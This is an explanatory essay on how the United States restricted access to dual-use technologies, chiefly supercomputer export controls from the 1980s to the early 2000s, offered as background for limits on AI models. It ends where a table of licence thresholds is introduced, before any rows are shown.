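# How governments and firms restricted access to GPS, satellite images, supercomputers and encryption, and what this suggests about AI models

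## Dual-use technologies and the ways access to them is limited

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Satellite navigation guides delivery vans and bombs, and the encryption that protects a bank transfer can also protect an army's orders. Governments usually want the trade and science that such technologies bring, but they don't want to equip their rivals. A common compromise is to let outsiders use the technology but withhold its best version. The United States has tried this with supercomputers, the Global Positioning System (GPS), encryption software and commercial satellite photographs. AI companies now do something similar with their strongest models, and governments have been involved in some of those decisions since June 2026.

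An access restriction is any measure that denies some users a technology, or gives them a weaker, later or conditional version of it. For example, thermal cameras form a picture from small differences in temperature, which helps firefighters see through smoke and soldiers find people in the dark. Many manufacturers sell the same model in two versions, according to the US Department of Energy's *HRP Job Aid*, a guide to recognising sensitive equipment. The fast version records more than 9 frames per second, often 30 or 60, and falls under US export control. The slow version records 9 or fewer, and a seller can send it without a licence to every country except a handful that the US government classes as supporters of terrorism. The slow version is fast enough for finding a draughty window but much less useful for following a moving vehicle, because a higher frame rate captures more of an object's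 path, as the US Commerce Department noted in the Federal Register (2009) when it revised the camera rules.

### Five forms of restriction

The slow camera is a weaker version of a better product. That is one of the five main ways in which governments and firms limit access:

- A weaker version: from 1990 to 2000 the United States deliberately added an error to the GPS signals that civilians received.
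- A delay: a satellite company holds back its pictures of a war zone until the troops in them have probably moved on, and then sells them as usual.
- A licence for each sale: a maker of supercomputers has to get its government's permission, buyer by buyer, before a machine goes abroad.
- An exclusive purchase: a government buys every commercial image of a battlefield so that nobody else can, as the United States did over Afghanistan in 2001.
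- A list of approved users: an AI company gives a few chosen organisations a model that it keeps from the public.

These ways of limiting access differ in how much judgement they demand. A degraded signal or a delay can treat all outsiders alike, which is cheap to run but affects harmless users as well as dangerous ones. A licence or an approved list requires someone to assess each applicant, which takes staff, time and information about the buyer. An exclusive purchase requires money but no legal power over the seller.

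A single measure often combines several forms of restriction. In the 2009 camera rule, the Commerce Department dropped its list-based licence requirement for sales to 36 countries, mostly allies, if the camera ran at 60 frames per second or less and had no more than 111,000 detector elements. It kept the requirement for better cameras and for cameras that a buyer meant to build into another product, though licences could name particular companies allowed to build them in. Exporters who no longer needed a licence had to report their sales twice a year, with the buyer's name and each camera's serial number.

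### Served and shipped technology

How long a restriction on access can last depends heavily on whether the technology is served or shipped. The operator supplies a served technology anew at each use, as with a satellite signal or an AI model running on its developer's computers. A shipped technology, such as a computer, a camera or a downloaded program, passes into the user's hands.

The operator of a served technology can change the terms of access at any moment. A GPS receiver calculates its position from continuous satellite signals, so an error the operator adds at the satellites reaches civilian receivers everywhere at once, and removing it restores their accuracy just as fast. A company that hosts an AI model has finer control because its users log in. It can close one account, block a country, or replace the model with a weaker one overnight.

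Once a computer is in a foreign laboratory, the seller can refuse spare parts, repairs and updates, which hurts the user over the years, but the machine keeps working. Software is even harder to take back because the user can copy it for free. The Commerce Department had to deal with slow cameras that exporters had already sent abroad, because software could raise their frame rate to that of cameras that needed a licence. The department had no practical way to recall the cameras, so in 2009 it required a licence for the software instead.

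Some products are partly served and partly shipped. A satellite company can refuse to take or sell new pictures, but it cannot withhold a picture from a customer who already has the file.

### How American export control works

The United States restricts shipped technology mainly through export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, administers the controls on dual-use items. Its Commerce Control List describes goods, software and technical knowledge in detail and gives each entry a code. According to BIS's *What is an ECCN?*, an exporter can find its product's code by comparing the product with the entries, asking the manufacturer, or asking BIS to decide. Many entries contain a control threshold, a measured level of performance above which the item needs a licence, such as the camera's 9 frames per second. A product that matches no entry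 usually needs no licence.

An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item, or knowledge of it, to a foreign country or person. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the destination as well as the product. Even an unlisted item can require a licence if the buyer is suspect or plans a forbidden use, or if the destination is under embargo. BIS can also send an individual company a private letter, which exporters call an is-informed letter, saying that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Still, BIS's *Part 730*, the official overview of the regulations, says that "a relatively small percentage" of exports need a licence application.

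The same overview defends all the technical detail on the grounds that precise numbers let exporters work out for themselves whether the controls apply to them, while vaguer criteria would leave them dependent on officials' rulings. That is a fair point, but precise numbers can go out of date. A number that picks out a rare and powerful machine one year may describe an office computer a few years later, and somebody then has to change it.

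Under US law, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country can also count as an export. If an engineer in California explains a controlled manufacturing process to a visiting colleague from abroad, the engineer has, in law, exported it to the colleague's home country. Officials call this a deemed export. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a conversation is enough, and so is letting the visitor inspect an item closely enough to learn the controlled knowledge. The rule has wide exceptions for permanent residents of the United States and for basic and applied research that scientists would ordinarily publish, according to BIS's *What is a deemed export?*. The rule covers source code, which people write and read, "but not object code", which computers run, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *15 C.F.R. § 734.13*. A foreign employee in an American office may therefore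 run a finished program even if the employer would need a licence to show them its source code.

Because export rules focused on what changes hands, they long left technology offered as a remote service almost untouched. BIS (2009) advised that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was a service outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, but it still needed a licence if it knew that it was directly helping with chemical or biological weapons, or with missiles in certain countries. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to programs. A foreigner who sends data to an American server and gets the results back has received no software, so there is no software export to license, even if the program is an encryption product that BIS would otherwise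 restrict.

That position became awkward once the US government wanted to withhold computing power itself. BIS restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China from October 2022, but Chinese companies could still use such chips remotely, as McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. Congressman Josh Gottheimer called this "simply renting what they can't buy", IANS reported in *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

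BIS closed part of the gap in November 2026. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will supply a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of them.

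Even here the control applies to the chip, a physical good that is shipped. Data centres that already had their chips and were serving such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence "or face future export restrictions". The threat is limited to future deliveries because BIS can't easily recover chips that have already been delivered. The older reasoning about hosted services also survives in part. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the law firm Wiley (2026) judges that the rule narrows the exemption considerably without overturning it. The rule also removed the control list's entry for the trained parameters of AI models, an entry that BIS had created in January 2025 and never enforced.

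### Foreign availability

One objection to export controls is that if the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere, an American company loses a sale and the buyer still gets the product. This is called foreign availability, meaning that a supplier outside the restricting country's control offers a comparable product.

American regulations turn the objection into a four-part test, set out in BIS's *Part 768*. The foreign item must be obtainable in practice, come from outside the United States, be of comparable quality, and be available in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. For a potential adversary, that means enough to meet the country's military needs, so a few smuggled machines would not qualify. A company that wants a control lifted submits evidence, such as a foreign manufacturer's catalogue or photographs, and the Secretary of Commerce then has four months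 to decide. If the Secretary agrees, the control is lifted unless there is a separate foreign-policy reason to refuse or the President decides that national security requires keeping it. A President who keeps a control on those grounds must negotiate with the governments of the supplying countries to cut off the alternative supply.

This procedure may have little effect today. The text in force in June 2026 still grouped Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, NATO members since 2004, with the countries that the controls are meant to keep technology from. It also excludes encryption products that the government moved from the weapons list to the Commerce list in 1996, even though foreign competition was an obvious argument against controlling them. But foreign availability also matters outside the formal procedure. BIS cited the growing number of foreign suppliers as one reason for easing the camera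 controls in 2009.

### The law behind the controls

The current legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in August 2018. For most of the two decades before that, the 1979 statute that had authorized them was no longer in force, and presidents maintained the regulations by declaring a national emergency and renewing the declaration every year, according to Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*.

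The Act is now a chapter of the United States Code, *Export Control Reform* (2019). It defines "dual-use" broadly, including civilian items that also have uses in terrorism or law enforcement. It requires the Commerce Department to keep the control list, lets it attach conditions to licences and suspend or revoke them, and provides for the notices to single companies. Congress asked for decisions on most licence applications within 30 days and barred any application fee. It also acknowledged in the statement of policy that controls by one country alone are generally less effective on items widely available abroad. Since August 2025, an amendment described in Morrison Foerster's *Export Control Transparency Act Signed into Law* (2025) has also required BIS to report to Congress every year on licensing for certain buyers and countries.

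### Why governments and firms restrict access

The Act states two motives. One is to preserve "the qualitative military superiority of the United States". The other is to prevent misuse, including terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and attacks on critical infrastructure. These motives can lead to different decisions about whether to sell to a friendly and well-run ally. A government worried about misuse could be willing to sell, but one protecting its military lead might refuse.

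A third motive is protecting a firm's market, though its place in the law is less clear. Congress wanted export controls to strengthen the defence industry, and BIS must refuse a licence if the export would do significant harm to that industry, for example by moving production of a military item abroad. Elsewhere in the Act, however, the competitiveness of American companies is a reason to limit controls, because controls lose them customers. A company needs no statute to restrict its own products, and may hold back its best version to charge more for it or to stop rivals from studying it.

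Some restrictions also hide embarrassing facts. The Act does not provide for this, and a government is unlikely to announce it as a purpose. It is also hard to prove, because the same restriction nearly always has a legitimate use. For example, withholding pictures of a battlefield protects the soldiers in them, but also keeps newspapers from checking what the bombs hit. The officials who sign such an order may disagree about which effect matters more.

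Stated reasons are therefore weak evidence of motive, and the pattern of exemptions is usually better evidence. If a restriction blocks a weapons laboratory but exempts a hospital, fear of misuse explains it well. If it also blocks allies, journalists and domestic competitors, there is probably another motive. This inference can fail when the technology doesn't allow the government to restrict some users and not others. For example, a civilian GPS receiver in a fishing boat gets the same degraded signal as one in an enemy truck, even if the government would have preferred to degrade only the signal to the truck.

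Comparing such different technologies requires asking the same questions about each restriction: whom it denied, what they went without, who was exempt, how long it held, what losses it caused, and why it ended. Duration needs care because a rule can stay in force for years after its targets have found a way round it, so the date of repeal is poor evidence of when it stopped working. Losses are easy to undercount because an exporter can add up its lost sales, but no one keeps accounts for the civilian users who made do with something worse. A restriction that collapsed because a foreign supplier appeared is a poor guide to a technology with no foreign supplier, but one that a government dropped because its own citizens had come to depend on the product may be a good guide.

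## Before 1995: supercomputers sold under government conditions

In the 1970s and 1980s a supercomputer was a single machine, usually costing $10 million or more, that did scientific arithmetic faster than anything else on the market. The American company Cray Research began selling its first models in the mid-1970s. Much of their speed came from vector processing, in which one instruction starts the same operation on a row of numbers. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) puts the early machines at a little over 100 million theoretical operations per second, while an ordinary desktop computer of 2004 could do dozens of times as many.

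Weather forecasters, oil companies and weapon designers all wanted supercomputers. A declassified memorandum in the State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985) listed nuclear weapon design, anti-submarine warfare and missile defence as uses that worried the US government. Code-breaking was another concern. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study for the US government, found that the export controls rested on three assumptions: that some important military problems required such computers, that hostile countries had the skill to use them, and that governments could control the machines. They judged that all three held during the Cold War.

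The third held because there were so few machines. In August 1985 the State Department counted 109 American-made supercomputers worldwide, excluding the Defense Department's, and 65 of them were in the United States. Japan was the only other country making them. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) says the machines were also large and needed the maker's support for years, so a buyer could hardly acquire and run one in secret.

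### CoCom and the agreement with Japan

From 1949, the United States and its allies coordinated their exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It met in Paris, kept a common list of restricted goods, and could block a member's sale. Until the mid-1980s, the controls covered nearly every computer bound for a communist country. CoCom dissolved in 1994, when its members could no longer agree on which countries to target.

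CoCom did not cover sales to countries outside the communist bloc, so a Soviet scientist might use a Western supercomputer in one of those countries. In March 1984 American officials decided to seek a joint rule with Japan. Japan agreed that every foreign sale would carry a clause barring citizens of CoCom's target countries, including China, from using the machine. West Germany joined the arrangement, and the governments kept its existence secret. The United States and Japan revised their agreement in 1986, 1990 and 1994.

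Americans disagreed about how well Japan kept its side of the agreement. The State Department praised it for refusing about three dozen visas to people who might have gained access to a supercomputer. Johnston reports that American manufacturers complained that Japan enforced the sales guidelines loosely and let its companies sell where American companies could not. Both may have been right, since Japan had much less to lose by turning away a visiting scientist than by turning away a customer.

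The United States had no equivalent rule at home. According to the State Department memorandum, scientists from the target countries had already spent hundreds of hours on American supercomputers. The memorandum set out three options for university and private machines: a complete ban, a ban with government-approved exceptions, or access through managers who would screen each program. Some in government were not convinced of the danger. The Energy Department and the White House science office said that nobody had briefed them on it. The National Science Foundation, which was paying for new university centres, said there were too many remote terminals to secure.

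Universities objected as well. A press report in the CIA's files quotes a Princeton official calling the access terms for the university's new centre "a tremendous infringement on academic freedom". In Physics Today, a sceptic argued in 1985 that computer time was so scarce and expensive that foreign visitors got very little of it, but conceded that companies such as Boeing sold time commercially.

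### The conditions of sale

The conditions attached to an exported machine formed its Supercomputer Safeguards Plan. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994), in *High-Performance Computing*, a joint American and Russian paper, divide them into "hard" controls, which prevent misuse, and "soft" controls, which detect it. The fullest public text is a later version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, which works roughly as follows:

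1. The exporter applies for a licence, and the buyer signs a plan containing whatever safeguards the US agencies demand.
2. The buyer promises not to use the computer for nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons. It may not resell, move or upgrade the machine without American permission.
3. The buyer keeps the computer in a secure building, with round-the-clock monitoring. Remote use requires separate approval.
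4. Security staff approve each user, issue the passwords and change them at unpredictable intervals. Citizens of listed countries may not run programs.
5. The computer logs who uses it. Staff check the logs, remove any program that breaks the conditions, and keep the records for at least two years.
6. American officials may inspect the site at short notice, examine the programs and compare the logs with the licence.

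The plan for the early 1990s was stricter in some ways. It banned all network connections and required staff to inspect the logs every day. In some cases, people from the supplier's side also stayed with the machine.

These conditions could be awkward for the people the computer was meant to help. When the Hong Kong Observatory received a Cray in the late 1990s, cameras watched it day and night. One of the senior forecasters told Tech Monitor that he could see the computer but was not allowed to use it.

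More fundamentally, the logs showed who had run which program and for how long, but Goodman, Levin and colleagues note that this was not enough to identify the problem the program was solving. The same kind of gas-flow calculation can be used for an engine or a warhead. The State Department expected that users who believed they were being monitored would not risk doing military work. That expectation seems reasonable for a visiting scientist, but less so for a government that owned the building and employed the security staff.

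### India's weather computer

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported in December 1986 that such a machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while a less powerful one took more than 150 hours, by which time more than six of the ten days would have passed. American officials hesitated because India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and bought most of its weapons from the Soviet Union.

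The United States and India spent a year deadlocked over safeguards. The United States reportedly wanted Americans to operate the computer and be allowed to make surprise inspections, which India rejected as an infringement of its sovereignty. Meanwhile, India showed interest in a Japanese supercomputer. Negotiators reached a deal in December 1986, reportedly after the Americans dropped both demands. President Reagan accepted it the following March in a letter to Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi (National Security Archive, 1987).

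India had asked for the two-processor Cray X-MP/24. In October 1987 it settled for the one-processor X-MP/14, at a price of $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. A member of parliament asked why India had accepted an inferior machine. The Indian government replied that the X-MP/24 was "not considered releasable", but that the smaller machine used identical processors and met India's needs (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A*, 1987).

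The national weather-forecasting centre, NCMRWF, inaugurated the computer on 25 March 1989. Despite the American concession on operators, the computer remained under direct US security until 1994, according to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996). The restrictions on users had some effect. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) cites Indian newspaper reports from 1992 that the centre had turned away aeronautical engineers who needed urgent calculations for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles.

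A second sale failed. Around 1990 Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but US agencies argued for two years about how to keep it from weapon designers, and India withdrew from the deal in December 1992. By then the design was 11 years old and nobody else wanted it. Cray stripped off the casing and used the computer to test parts for other machines.

### Did denial create India's supercomputer industry?

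In 1988 India founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) to build its own supercomputer. According to C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India*, the goal was a peak speed of one gigaflops, or a billion arithmetic operations per second, within three years and for 300 million rupees. The result was the PARAM 8000 of 1991, a parallel computer, which splits a problem among many cheap processors instead of giving it to one very fast one.

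There is good evidence for part of the usual story that the United States refused India a Cray and so created a competitor. Venkataraman (1996), in *Parallel Computers*, recalls that in March 1987 the defence minister's scientific adviser told him that the combat aircraft programme needed a supercomputer, that it could not get a Cray, and that India would have to build its own. Venkataraman led that project, which produced a 128-processor machine called PACE by 1992. Reagan approved the weather computer in March 1987 as well, but the safeguards kept defence engineers from using it.

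The story fits C-DAC less well, because India founded it after the United States had agreed to sell the X-MP/14 and about two years before Cray built the Bangalore machine. The failure of that second sale therefore cannot explain why PARAM exists, though frustration with the earlier negotiations is probably part of the reason. But India had been trying to make computers since the early 1950s, and Venkataraman blames its shortage of large machines in the following decades partly on American reluctance to sell, but also on a lack of foreign currency, pressure to buy from a state-owned manufacturer, and officials who knew little about computers.

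The Indian machines also depended on foreign technology. The PARAM 8000 used transputers, British processors designed to be linked together, and PACE used American processors from Motorola. Venkataraman's team designed a chip three times as fast as the Motorola part it replaced, but they had to have it manufactured abroad, and it arrived after newer processors had overtaken it. Despite American controls on complete supercomputers, India could still buy the components for a different kind, and it had the engineers to assemble them.

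Auerbach reported in 1993 that the latest PARAM model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, though far weaker than Cray's best. That may be true of the model's theoretical peak. Later accounts apply the figure to the PARAM 8000, where it can't be right. Even if the PARAM 8000 reached its target of one gigaflops, a Cray 28 times slower would have managed only 36 megaflops (millions of operations per second), while Cray's small Y-MP/EL of the early 1990s had a peak of 133 megaflops with a single processor. EncycloReader, a copy of Wikipedia, repeats the claim but gives the PARAM 8000's speed as 100 to 200 megaflops, which makes the comparison even less plausible.

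Peak speed also overstates what a parallel computer can do, because processors sit idle unless software divides the work well and delivers data on time, and some problems can't be divided. Still, PARAM was useful and cheap, at $350,000 against $10 million for a basic Cray. According to Martin and Raghuram, C-DAC had sold 30 of them by 1996, but only four went abroad. Auerbach had listed at least five foreign buyers three years earlier, so the number of foreign sales is uncertain. According to figures in India Environment Portal's *High tech competition*, development took 300 person-years and cost 370 million rupees, more than the price of an advanced Cray.

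India kept buying foreign supercomputers when it could. Its weather centre bought Crays in 2001, 2006 and 2017 and IBM machines in 2010 and 2013. The Washington Post's *Made in America* (1998) reported that in 1996 the American company Digital Equipment shipped a supercomputer to the Bangalore institute that had never received its Cray. CIOL's *the supercomputer commodity* later reported that eight of the world's 500 fastest computers were in India, none of them Indian-made.

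A Cray official said that the US government had "essentially created competition" for American manufacturers, but Gary Milhollin, who directed a group campaigning against the spread of nuclear weapons, thought the policy was vindicated because India had been forced to build its own machines. He argued against selling an assault rifle "just because somebody can make a pistol." The sales figures suggest that the competition was modest, at least abroad. Milhollin's argument depends on how much waiting for PACE and PARAM set back India's weapon programmes, which nobody seems to have measured.

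### Soviet computers and the needs of weapon designers

The Soviet Union had to rely much more on its own technology. Goodman, Levin and colleagues list the Elbrus-2 of 1985, which had up to ten processors and ran at 125 million instructions per second, and the PS-2100 of 1988, which had up to 640 processors and reached 1.5 billion. Both went into series production. A vector machine rated at one gigaflops was still a prototype in 1990, shortly before Cray introduced a 16-gigaflops model.

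The controls were one reason for this gap. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart found few cases in which a hostile country had covertly acquired and used a Western supercomputer. But the Soviet government also forbade its computer designers to use Western components. Soviet industry worked within a cumbersome economic system and could not reliably mass-produce chips with more than about 30,000 transistors, so it might well have fallen behind even without an embargo.

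The effect on Soviet weapons is harder to establish. Soviet scientists worked hard on mathematical methods that needed less computing, and the Russians who co-wrote the joint paper thought this had worked very well for high-priority projects. One of them, Ivan Sofronov, headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons laboratory, so he was in a position to know. But he also had a reason to defend his laboratory's work, and little about these methods had been published in the West for others to check.

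Critics of the controls pointed out that the first atomic bombs were designed with slide rules. McLoughlin and Fergusson accept this, and add that many experts thought ordinary commercial computers were enough to design a nuclear weapon. The case for the controls concerns later generations of weapons. Faster computers help designers make warheads smaller and more efficient, so one missile can carry several. These computers can also replace some test explosions, which saves money and hides progress from other countries.

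However, simulation relies on data from real nuclear tests, which few countries have and all of them guard closely. A country that had never tested a weapon would therefore gain much less from a Cray than the Soviet Union, which had plenty of data but slow computers. India had set off only one nuclear explosion, in 1974, when it asked for its weather computer, so it was much closer to the position of a country with no tests. Supercomputer controls were better suited to slowing the improvement of an existing arsenal than to preventing a first bomb.

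## 1995 to 2006: computer export limits and the rising speed of ordinary machines

In 1985 the State Department could count the American-made supercomputers in the world. By 1995 this was hardly possible, because manufacturers were building fast computers out of several mass-produced processors and selling them through dealers. The US government still needed a rule for which computers required an export licence, and it based the rule on speed.

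### Measuring speed in MTOPS

According to a 1995 Stanford study by Goodman and colleagues, the United States and Japan controlled about ten named computer models for the first seven years of their agreement. In 1991 the two countries replaced the list with a threshold of 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. CoCom had adopted MTOPS as its measure the year before. It describes the most work a computer could do at full capacity. The formula counts several kinds of arithmetic, adjusts for the length of the numbers and combines all the processors into one total. An exporter can calculate it from the machine's design, but the result doesn't show how fast the machine will solve a particular problem.

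The threshold soon became outdated. By 1993 it covered some workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers used, so workstation makers had to follow rules meant for supercomputers. The Clinton administration wanted to raise it to 2,000 MTOPS but settled for 1,500 in February 1994. McLoughlin and Fergusson attribute the lower figure to Japanese objections, while Johnston attributes it to lobbying by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

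### The four country tiers

President Clinton announced a much larger change in October 1995, and it took effect the following January. *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), from the Bureau of Export Administration (which later became BIS), removed the word "supercomputer" from the rules and sorted countries into four tiers by risk.

| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a licence |
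|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia | Never |
| 2 | 106, including South Korea, Poland, South Africa and most of Latin America | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, above 7,000 for all buyers |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | For practically any computer |

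"Military" buyers in the third tier included anyone working on missiles or on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A Chinese missile institute therefore needed a licence to buy a 5,000 MTOPS computer, while a Chinese university did not. The exporter had to work out which kind of buyer it had, and to record the user, purpose and value of every sale of 2,000 MTOPS or more.

The number of computer export licences the government approved fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a review by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. Over the same period, recorded exports of high-performance computers rose from 301 machines to 3,330, even though the 1997 figure left out machines between 1,500 and 2,000 MTOPS. Most of these exports went to first-tier countries.

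### Where a threshold makes sense

The Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned the Stanford study to help them choose the new limits. Goodman and colleagues did the work in about three months and published it in November 1995, a month after Clinton's announcement. They argued that a sensible threshold has to lie between two speeds.

The lower one, the floor, is the speed of the fastest computer that a determined foreign buyer could get despite the rules. A limit below the floor costs American companies sales without stopping such buyers. To estimate the floor, the team looked at each type of machine's price, size, number sold and number of dealers, and at how easily an owner could add processors. They assumed that a new model would be beyond control within two years, partly because by then its first owners would be replacing it and the manufacturer would lose track of the old machines.

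The upper speed, or ceiling, is the speed of the slowest computer that can do an important military job that freely obtainable machines cannot. An export limit above the ceiling would let foreign buyers get a computer that can do that job. To find the ceiling, the team interviewed people who ran military computations and used a Defense Department database of roughly 700 projects.

They put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997. That forecast was the main basis for the government's figure of 7,000. Above the floor, they found research and weapon-design uses starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and operational uses starting at about 10,000. The operational uses included detailed weather forecasts for military operations, battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles.

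By these figures, the gap between floor and ceiling was already closing. Goodman and colleagues expected the floor to overtake the first group of uses within two years and to exceed 16,000 MTOPS, well above the start of the second group, before 2000. A threshold could survive only if the armed forces kept finding important new uses for still faster machines. The team suspected that ordinary computers could already handle most military uses, or would by the end of the decade, and wanted the government to review the limits every year. The government next raised the third-tier limits in 1999.

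### The auditors' criticism

GAO thought the government had relaxed the controls on weak evidence. It said Goodman and colleagues hadn't measured how many computers reached forbidden buyers or what it would cost to stop this, so their claim that certain machines were uncontrollable was largely an assertion. They also hadn't studied what China, Russia or India could do with faster computers, although their contract asked for it. The military uses on their list were all American. Officials could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS as the military limit when the study put the floor at twice that.

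GAO also looked for foreign suppliers and found few. Three Japanese companies competed with American ones worldwide, and a German company had made several sales to third-tier countries. These suppliers' governments had their own controls.

The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War idea, and that controls should instead consider availability anywhere, including the tens of thousands or more machines already installed around the world. It added that computing power was a secondary consideration for many weapons. GAO asked for the research behind these claims and received none. GAO also pointed out that Commerce had told Congress in March of that year that the key was "setting control levels above foreign availability". The Defense Department said that the Stanford study was only one of many sources. GAO examined the four sources that officials named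 and found that the study was the only one they cited consistently.

GAO was right about the missing evidence, but the lack of foreign suppliers doesn't prove that the United States could keep track of its own machines. GAO's findings on tracking support Goodman and colleagues. One manufacturer had reported its dealers as the final users of its computers and listed the purpose of several sales as "resale".

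The gap in knowledge about foreign military needs was more serious, because the ceiling depended on those needs. Goodman admitted the gap and said that the US government did not collect such data systematically. An Energy Department study of nuclear weapons needs, finished in June 1998, concluded that China's programme had the most to gain from faster computers. It also concluded that India and Pakistan could make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS now that they had data from their nuclear tests that May. Those machines were below the floor, so if the study and the estimate of the floor were both right, no enforceable threshold could have kept useful computers from Indian and Pakistani weapon designers.

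### American computers in Russian weapons laboratories

In late 1996 the administration refused requests by Hewlett-Packard and IBM to sell computers to Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy. In February 1997 the minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had American machines anyway. Silicon Graphics, which had bought Cray Research the year before, had supplied several without a licence to Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Johnston cites press reports that they ran at about 4,500 MTOPS. GAO later calculated that the laboratory could link them into a system of 9,000 or perhaps 14,000 MTOPS.

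The sale, at 4,500 MTOPS, would have been legal if the buyer had been civilian. The head of Silicon Graphics said the Russians had told the company that the machines were for environmental science, and added that "we were naïve here in Silicon Valley". But the buyer had used its official name, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics. A 1995 Commerce Department directory for exporters listed the institute as a nuclear weapons design facility, and the institute's own website described it in much the same way. Silicon Graphics was still under criminal investigation in 1998.

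IBM computers turned up at Arzamas-16, the other main weapons laboratory. GAO counts 17 machines, while McLoughlin and Fergusson count 16. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary, IBM East Europe/Asia, pleaded guilty to 17 violations and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million, or $500,000 per violation. The United States demanded the computers back, but after two years of negotiation Russia moved them to a new commercial computing centre in the same town, which opened in October 1999.

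In a similar case, a Hong Kong dealer sold a Sun Microsystems machine to a military research institute in Changsha, China. The machine came back to the United States in November 1997. Gary Milhollin, the arms-control campaigner who had defended the refusal to sell India a Cray, called the tier rules a "dishonor system" that rewarded exporters for not looking closely at their customers. He doubted that anyone in Washington would have known of the Russian sales if Mikhailov had not boasted about them.

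Congress responded in the defence authorization act of November 1997. An exporter now had to give the government 10 days' notice before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country, and if any one of five agencies objected, the sale needed a licence. The Commerce Department had to check every such machine after delivery. To raise the notice level, the President had to send Congress a justification and wait 180 days.

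The checks were weak. Inspectors could confirm that a computer was in the right building, but GAO found that they had no computer training and that owners could easily hide what a machine was calculating. China allowed no such visits before June 1998. By January 2002 the backlog had reached about 700 inspections, some of them for computers no longer fast enough to be controlled. Enforcement of the older safeguards plans was also poor. Commerce officials told GAO that they no longer reviewed usage logs and had made no short-notice visits.

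### What the manufacturers and their critics wanted

Manufacturers had been lobbying against the limits since before Clinton took office. In 1994 the Council on Competitiveness, which favoured freer trade, estimated that the remaining controls meant $640 million in lost sales and 12,240 lost jobs. That year a Sun Microsystems executive told Congress that the company's products had an average life of 18 months. A 180-day wait would take up a third of that time.

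The industry made its fullest case in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers* (2000). Dan Hoydysh, speaking for a coalition of computer makers, said they wanted to sell business servers with two, four or eight processors, while a real supercomputer had thousands. One at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had 9,632. He argued that exports paid for the research that kept American industry ahead, and that this lead protected the country better than controls did. He also said four of the ten largest server companies were foreign, and asked Congress to cut the waiting period to 30 days.

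His opponents at the hearing had different objections. Harold Johnson of GAO complained that officials had raised the limits four times since 1993 without saying which military uses they wanted to prevent. He added that they were basing the limits on processors that manufacturers said they would sell, before anyone had bought them. (The 180-day wait may have encouraged this, since a limit based on current sales would be half a year out of date when it took effect.) Robert Lieberman, the Defense Department's audit chief, wanted his department to have a say before any product came off the control list.

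Milhollin attacked the principle that the United States should stop controlling anything that sells in large numbers or that foreigners also make. He applied it to other controlled goods, including the precision switches that set off nuclear weapons. Iraq had recently tried to buy 120 of these switches as spare parts for kidney machines, and he thought the bill then before the Senate would have allowed their free export.

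Hoydysh's distinction between a server and a supercomputer was sound as long as the servers stayed separate. His economic argument was weaker for the countries in dispute. Only 220 of the 3,967 high-performance computers that American companies exported between January 1996 and September 1997 went to third-tier countries. McLoughlin and Fergusson calculate that even in 2004 China bought only about 3 per cent of American exports of computers and components. Senator Fred Thompson, the committee's chairman, pointed out that the waiting period only delayed the date on which a whole class of computers stopped needing licences, and never held up an individual sale. Congress later cut the period to 60 days.

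### How fast the limits rose

The table shows the speed above which a civilian buyer in the third tier needed a licence. The figures come from the Bureau of Export Administration's 1996 rule, its *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), and McLoughlin and Fergusson.

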